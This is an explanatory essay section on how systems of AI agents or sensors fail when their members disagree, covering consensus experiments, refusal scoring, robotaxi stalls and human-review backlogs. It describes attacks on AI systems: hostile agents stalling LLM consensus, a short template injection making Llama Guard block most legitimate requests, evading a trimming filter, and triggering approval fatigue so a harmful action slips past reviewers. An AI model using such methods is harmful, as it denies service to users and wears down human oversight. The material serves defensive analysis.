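Even without an attacker, it can be impossible to guarantee that a system's members will ever agree. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) cites a 1985 proof by Fischer and colleagues that if messages can take any length of time and even one member may fail, no procedure without randomness can guarantee that the others will agree. The 2026 design puts safety first, so its agents don't act until they agree. It has no timeout or other way to end a long delay, a problem the paper leaves to future work.

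### Groups that run out of time

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether language models can agree when they have no reason to prefer one answer over another. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In each round, every agent proposed a number, gave a reason, read the others' messages and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. A group succeeded if all its honest agents ended with the same number and at least one of them had started with it.

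Groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents with no hostile members succeeded in 41.6% of 600 runs. The larger of the two models, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% for groups of four to 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Just warning Qwen3-14B that hostile agents might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four hostile agents to eight honest copies of Qwen3-14B. They report that even one made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly failed by running out of time, and rarely settled on a bad number. A single hostile agent couldn't have caused this with its vote alone, because stopping the game took only six votes and there were eight honest agents. It must have kept the honest agents from settling on a number, or from recognising that they had. It only had to prevent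 agreement, whereas the trained insider in the debate experiments had to persuade honest models of a chosen wrong answer.

An ordinary program can prevent much of this. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) ran a similar game with 15 honest copies of a small Llama model. Before each agent saw the latest proposals, a filter removed the highest and lowest numbers, as many from each end as there were hostile agents. With one hostile agent, for example, the proposals 18, 20, 21, 23 and 50 would become 20, 21 and 23. Against four hostile agents, groups without the filter agreed in 0% to 50% of runs, depending on how much randomness the models' settings allowed, while groups with the filter agreed in 90% to 100%.

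The test was easy for the filter because the hostile agents didn't know about it and proposed extreme numbers. Anand and Pappas point out that an attacker who proposed numbers within the honest agents' range could get past the filter. The method also requires answers that can be ranked from lowest to highest, which rules out traffic-sign labels.

Designs that put one member in charge can also stall when that member is hostile. Lee and colleagues describe an earlier system in which the models elect a leader, and several hostile leaders in a row force repeated, resource-intensive elections.

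### Rejecting the input

The simplest fallback is to refuse any input that the systems disagree about. Researchers often count a refusal as a success for the defence. Under the contest rules in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2018), a model could refuse every adversarial input without penalty if it was at least 80% accurate on a set of ordinary pictures.

Abbasi, Rajabi and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble*, similarly counted an attack as successful only if their system accepted a wrong label. The system combined networks that each specialised in some of the possible labels, and it rejected a picture if the relevant specialists disagreed and the combined confidence was low. One white-box attack on small colour photographs succeeded 86.2% of the time against a single network and 34.1% against the specialists. The other 65.9% includes every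 photograph the system rejected, and an attacker who wanted rejections would count those as successes.

The refusals also affected ordinary users, because the share of unaltered photographs that the system got wrong or needlessly rejected rose from 12.1% with one network to 21.3% with the specialists. Wei and Liu describe the opposite scoring rule for majority votes, which counts a vote without a majority as an error. The reported success rates of two defences can therefore be very different mainly because refusals were scored differently.

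An attacker who repeatedly triggers refusals can shut a user out of a service. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed this with Llama Guard 3, a model that screens requests to a chatbot for unsafe content. They assumed the attacker could slip text into the template that a user's software adds to every request, for example through a software flaw or by offering a doctored template for download. About 30 harmless-looking characters made the filter block over 97% of legitimate requests.

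Zhang and colleagues attacked a single filter, but the result also applies to a group in which any member can block a request. Repeated false alarms may lead an operator to loosen the rule, which would make it easier for the attacker to force a wrong decision later.

### Stopping the vehicle

If a car stops whenever it is unsure about the road ahead, an attacker may be able to exploit that caution. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Too Afraid to Drive*, looked for ways to do this with ordinary objects. They found nine flaws in the planning software of Apollo and Autoware, seven of which could make a car stop permanently.

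One flaw came from a safety margin. Apollo's software kept 0.4 metres clear of every stationary obstacle and treated a lane as blocked if the remaining space was narrower than the 2.11-metre-wide car. If a lane is 2.9 metres wide and there is a cardboard box just outside each edge, the software calculates 2.9 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 2.1 metres of usable space and stops the car, although the lane is empty. Better sensor fusion wouldn't help, because the sensors already locate the boxes correctly.

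Wan and colleagues suggest that a rival company might do this to ruin a taxi service's reputation, or that someone might block the road outside a fire station. Protesters have already used the same weakness. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2023 a group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people in San Francisco to put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. According to Mission Local, the cars treated a cone as a sign of an emergency and stopped. KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that the group stopped dozens of cars in two weeks, and that each was stuck until a technician came to reset it.

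Someone who gains from stopping a car may also be targeting its passenger. KQED reported that two men stood in front of a Waymo taxi in San Francisco and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. The car behaved correctly by not driving into them, but that left her trapped.

None of these cases involved sensors that disagreed, but they show that an attacker can exploit a car that stops whenever it is uncertain. A selective attack on one sensor could create that uncertainty without leaving a cone as evidence.

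### Deferring to one member

A designer can avoid deadlock by naming one member whose answer counts when the members disagree. In a system with two members, A and B, naming A makes B useless. The system gives A's answer whether or not B agrees, so an attacker can ignore B.

With three members, the system might defer to a preferred classifier only when there is no majority. An attacker still has to fool two members to force a wrong label, but the two no longer have to make the same mistake. If the preferred classifier reads 70, another reads 50 and the third correctly reads 20, the system reports 70. If no member were preferred, it would report nothing.

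Elon Musk has argued for using fewer kinds of sensor because different kinds can disagree. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in a 2025 post that Electrek (2025) reproduced, adding that the ambiguity increases risk and that Tesla had turned off its cars' radars. A car that relies on cameras alone avoids this kind of disagreement, but it loses the warning that a second type of sensor could give, so an attack on the cameras is more likely to cause an undetected error. Futurism noted that Waymo, which uses cameras, lidar and radar, was widely considered well ahead of Tesla in autonomy.

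Some systems choose which member handles each input. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, attacked a system in which a small network, the rejector, decides whether a model or one of several experts should label a photograph. They altered photographs only to mislead the rejector, and assumed that the experts' answers stayed the same. Sending the photographs to the weakest expert lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 13.4%. An attacker could also overload one expert, or profit by steering questions to an expert who charges for each answer.

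Montreuil and colleagues also trained a rejector to resist such attacks. It kept accuracy at 64.8% under the same attack, but lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs to 67.0%. That is a good trade if attacks are likely, though the system still relies on a single rejector for every input.

### Calling a person

A person can often resolve a disagreement that the systems can't, but people can handle only so many requests. Suppose 20 operators each need two minutes per request, so together they can handle 600 an hour. If 900 arrive in an hour, 300 will still be waiting at the end of it, and the next to arrive will wait half an hour.

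Something similar happened by accident in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a spike in these requests, which created a backlog and added to congestion, although the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

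The local transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more serious disruption. It reports that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled, that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and that one ambulance was delayed 40 minutes. Waymo told city officials that the surge had also slowed its answers on the hotline for emergency crews, but would not disclose how many cars each remote operator covers.

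The power cut made the cars uncertain, and no attacker was involved. But someone who could make many cars uncertain at once might cause the same backlog. Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they can proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also means people check fewer decisions.

Repeated requests for approval can also wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to cause this fatigue. An attacker could trigger many harmless disagreements and then slip in a harmful one. The same document reports Microsoft's view that systems should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. That limits the workload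 in normal use, but an attacker who can make members disagree can also make routine actions look uncertain.

### How often honest advisers split

An alarm triggered by any disagreement would go off often even without attackers. Suppose five advisers independently answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 90% of the time. All five are right on 59% of questions (0.9⁵) and all five are wrong on one in 100,000, so they disagree on the remaining 41%. The table breaks this down by vote split.

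| Split | How often it occurs | How often the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 59.05% | 99.998% |
| 4–1 | 32.85% | 99.86% |
| 3–2 | 8.10% | 90% |

When the alarm goes off, the majority is still right about 98% of the time. If one question in 1,000 is an attack, and every attack makes the advisers disagree, then 1,000 questions will set off about 410 alarms, only one of which comes from an attack.

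Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, showed that adding advisers makes visible dissent more common. They defined visible dissent as at least two votes on each side, because a lone dissenter may simply have made a mistake. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time, but the user sees this kind of dissent on 61% of questions.

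For less accurate advisers, visible dissent can become more likely than a correct majority. This happens from six advisers if each is right 60% of the time, and from 14 if each is right 70% of the time. It never happens if each is right at least 80% of the time. (A vote can be both divided and correct, so the two probabilities can add up to more than 100%.)

The size of a split is more informative than whether there is one. If each adviser is right with probability p, a majority that leads by d votes has odds of (p / (1 − p))ᵈ to 1 of being right. With p = 0.7, an 8–6 majority is right 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.8% for votes of 14 advisers overall. An alarm that ignores 4–1 splits would therefore go off much less often and still catch most accidental errors. But it would miss an attacker who had deceived only one adviser and was waiting for others to make mistakes.

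Real models share errors, so they usually disagree less often than this. In simulations by Sasahara and colleagues, correlated advisers raised fewer alarms, but their agreement was also weaker evidence that they were right. Bagnall and colleagues trained a group of models to disagree on abnormal inputs. This could make an alarm more selective, though harmless noise often triggered theirs too.

### When stopping is worth the cost

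Defenders of these alarms reply that a disagreement which somebody notices is better than an error which nobody does. Whether they are right depends on what the fallback costs. Let F be the cost of using the fallback, W the cost of a wrong decision and w the probability that the majority is wrong after a given split. If right decisions cost nothing, the fallback is worth using when

F < w × W.

With the five advisers, the chance w that the majority is wrong is 10% after a 3–2 split, so using the fallback is worthwhile if a wrong decision would be more than ten times as bad as doing so. After a 4–1 split, a wrong decision would have to be more than 730 times as bad. For an alarm that treats every disagreement alike, the threshold is about 48 times.

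*Playing it Safe* (2019) gives the example of a medical model that flags a possible attack and requests further tests. An extra blood test does far less harm than a missed cancer, so even frequent alarms could be worthwhile. Frequent refusals are harder to justify in a chatbot, since a wrong answer to most harmless questions would do little damage. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) proposes making the penalty for refusing an input depend on how much the attacker has altered it. A designer could then set a heavy penalty for refusing a barely altered picture and little or none for refusing a badly distorted one.

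The figures for w cover only accidental mistakes, so they are too low if an attacker has deceived several advisers, and that favours the fallback. But an attacker can also trigger the fallback repeatedly. If a wrong payment costs £10,000 and a manual check costs £5, the attacker has to force 2,000 checks to do as much damage as one wrong payment. That many checks would probably reveal the attack, whereas a single wrong payment might go unnoticed.

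The calculation is less favourable when each use of the fallback delays the next, as in a queue for remote operators. It also fails if the fallback is dangerous. Wan and colleagues warn that an attacker could cause emergency braking on a motorway exit ramp, which might lead to the kind of crash the designer wanted to avoid.
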